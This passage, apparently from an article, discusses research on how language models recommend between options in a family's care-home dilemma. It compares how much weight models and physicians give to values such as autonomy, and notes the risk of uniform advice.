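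When the researchers removed the instruction requiring a choice, about 99% of responses still recommended one of the options. This doesn't show that models would do the same for an ordinary user, because the prompt still cast the model as an experienced physician and presented exactly two recommendations.

Such an answer might be more useful to the daughter than a list. She would learn the reasons for each option and get a recommendation, and the model's consistency would address the objection that models give arbitrary advice. But that consistency becomes a drawback when many families ask. If doctors would split 55 to 45 on whether a patient like her mother should go into a care home, the advice families heard would depend on which doctor they asked. A consistent model would give nearly all of them the same advice, even if their priorities differed from the ones built into it.

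Those priorities can differ from physicians' priorities. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to the four values. The physicians as a group gave autonomy 43.7% of the weight, while GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro each gave it between 6.1% and 12.8%. The exact weights are uncertain because they depend on which values the researchers thought each option served. When other physicians reclassified the options, the most heavily weighted value stayed the same for only six of the 12 models.

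The models differed in outlook, and the researchers found no significant difference between their variety and that among physicians. The daughter could therefore get something like a second opinion by asking another company's model. But she would have to know that this was worth doing, and a confident recommendation that mentions both sides gives little hint that another model might choose differently. A developer could add a sentence saying which value decided the recommendation. Then, if the model put her mother's safety first and the daughter would put her mother's wishes first, she would know which part of the advice to question.
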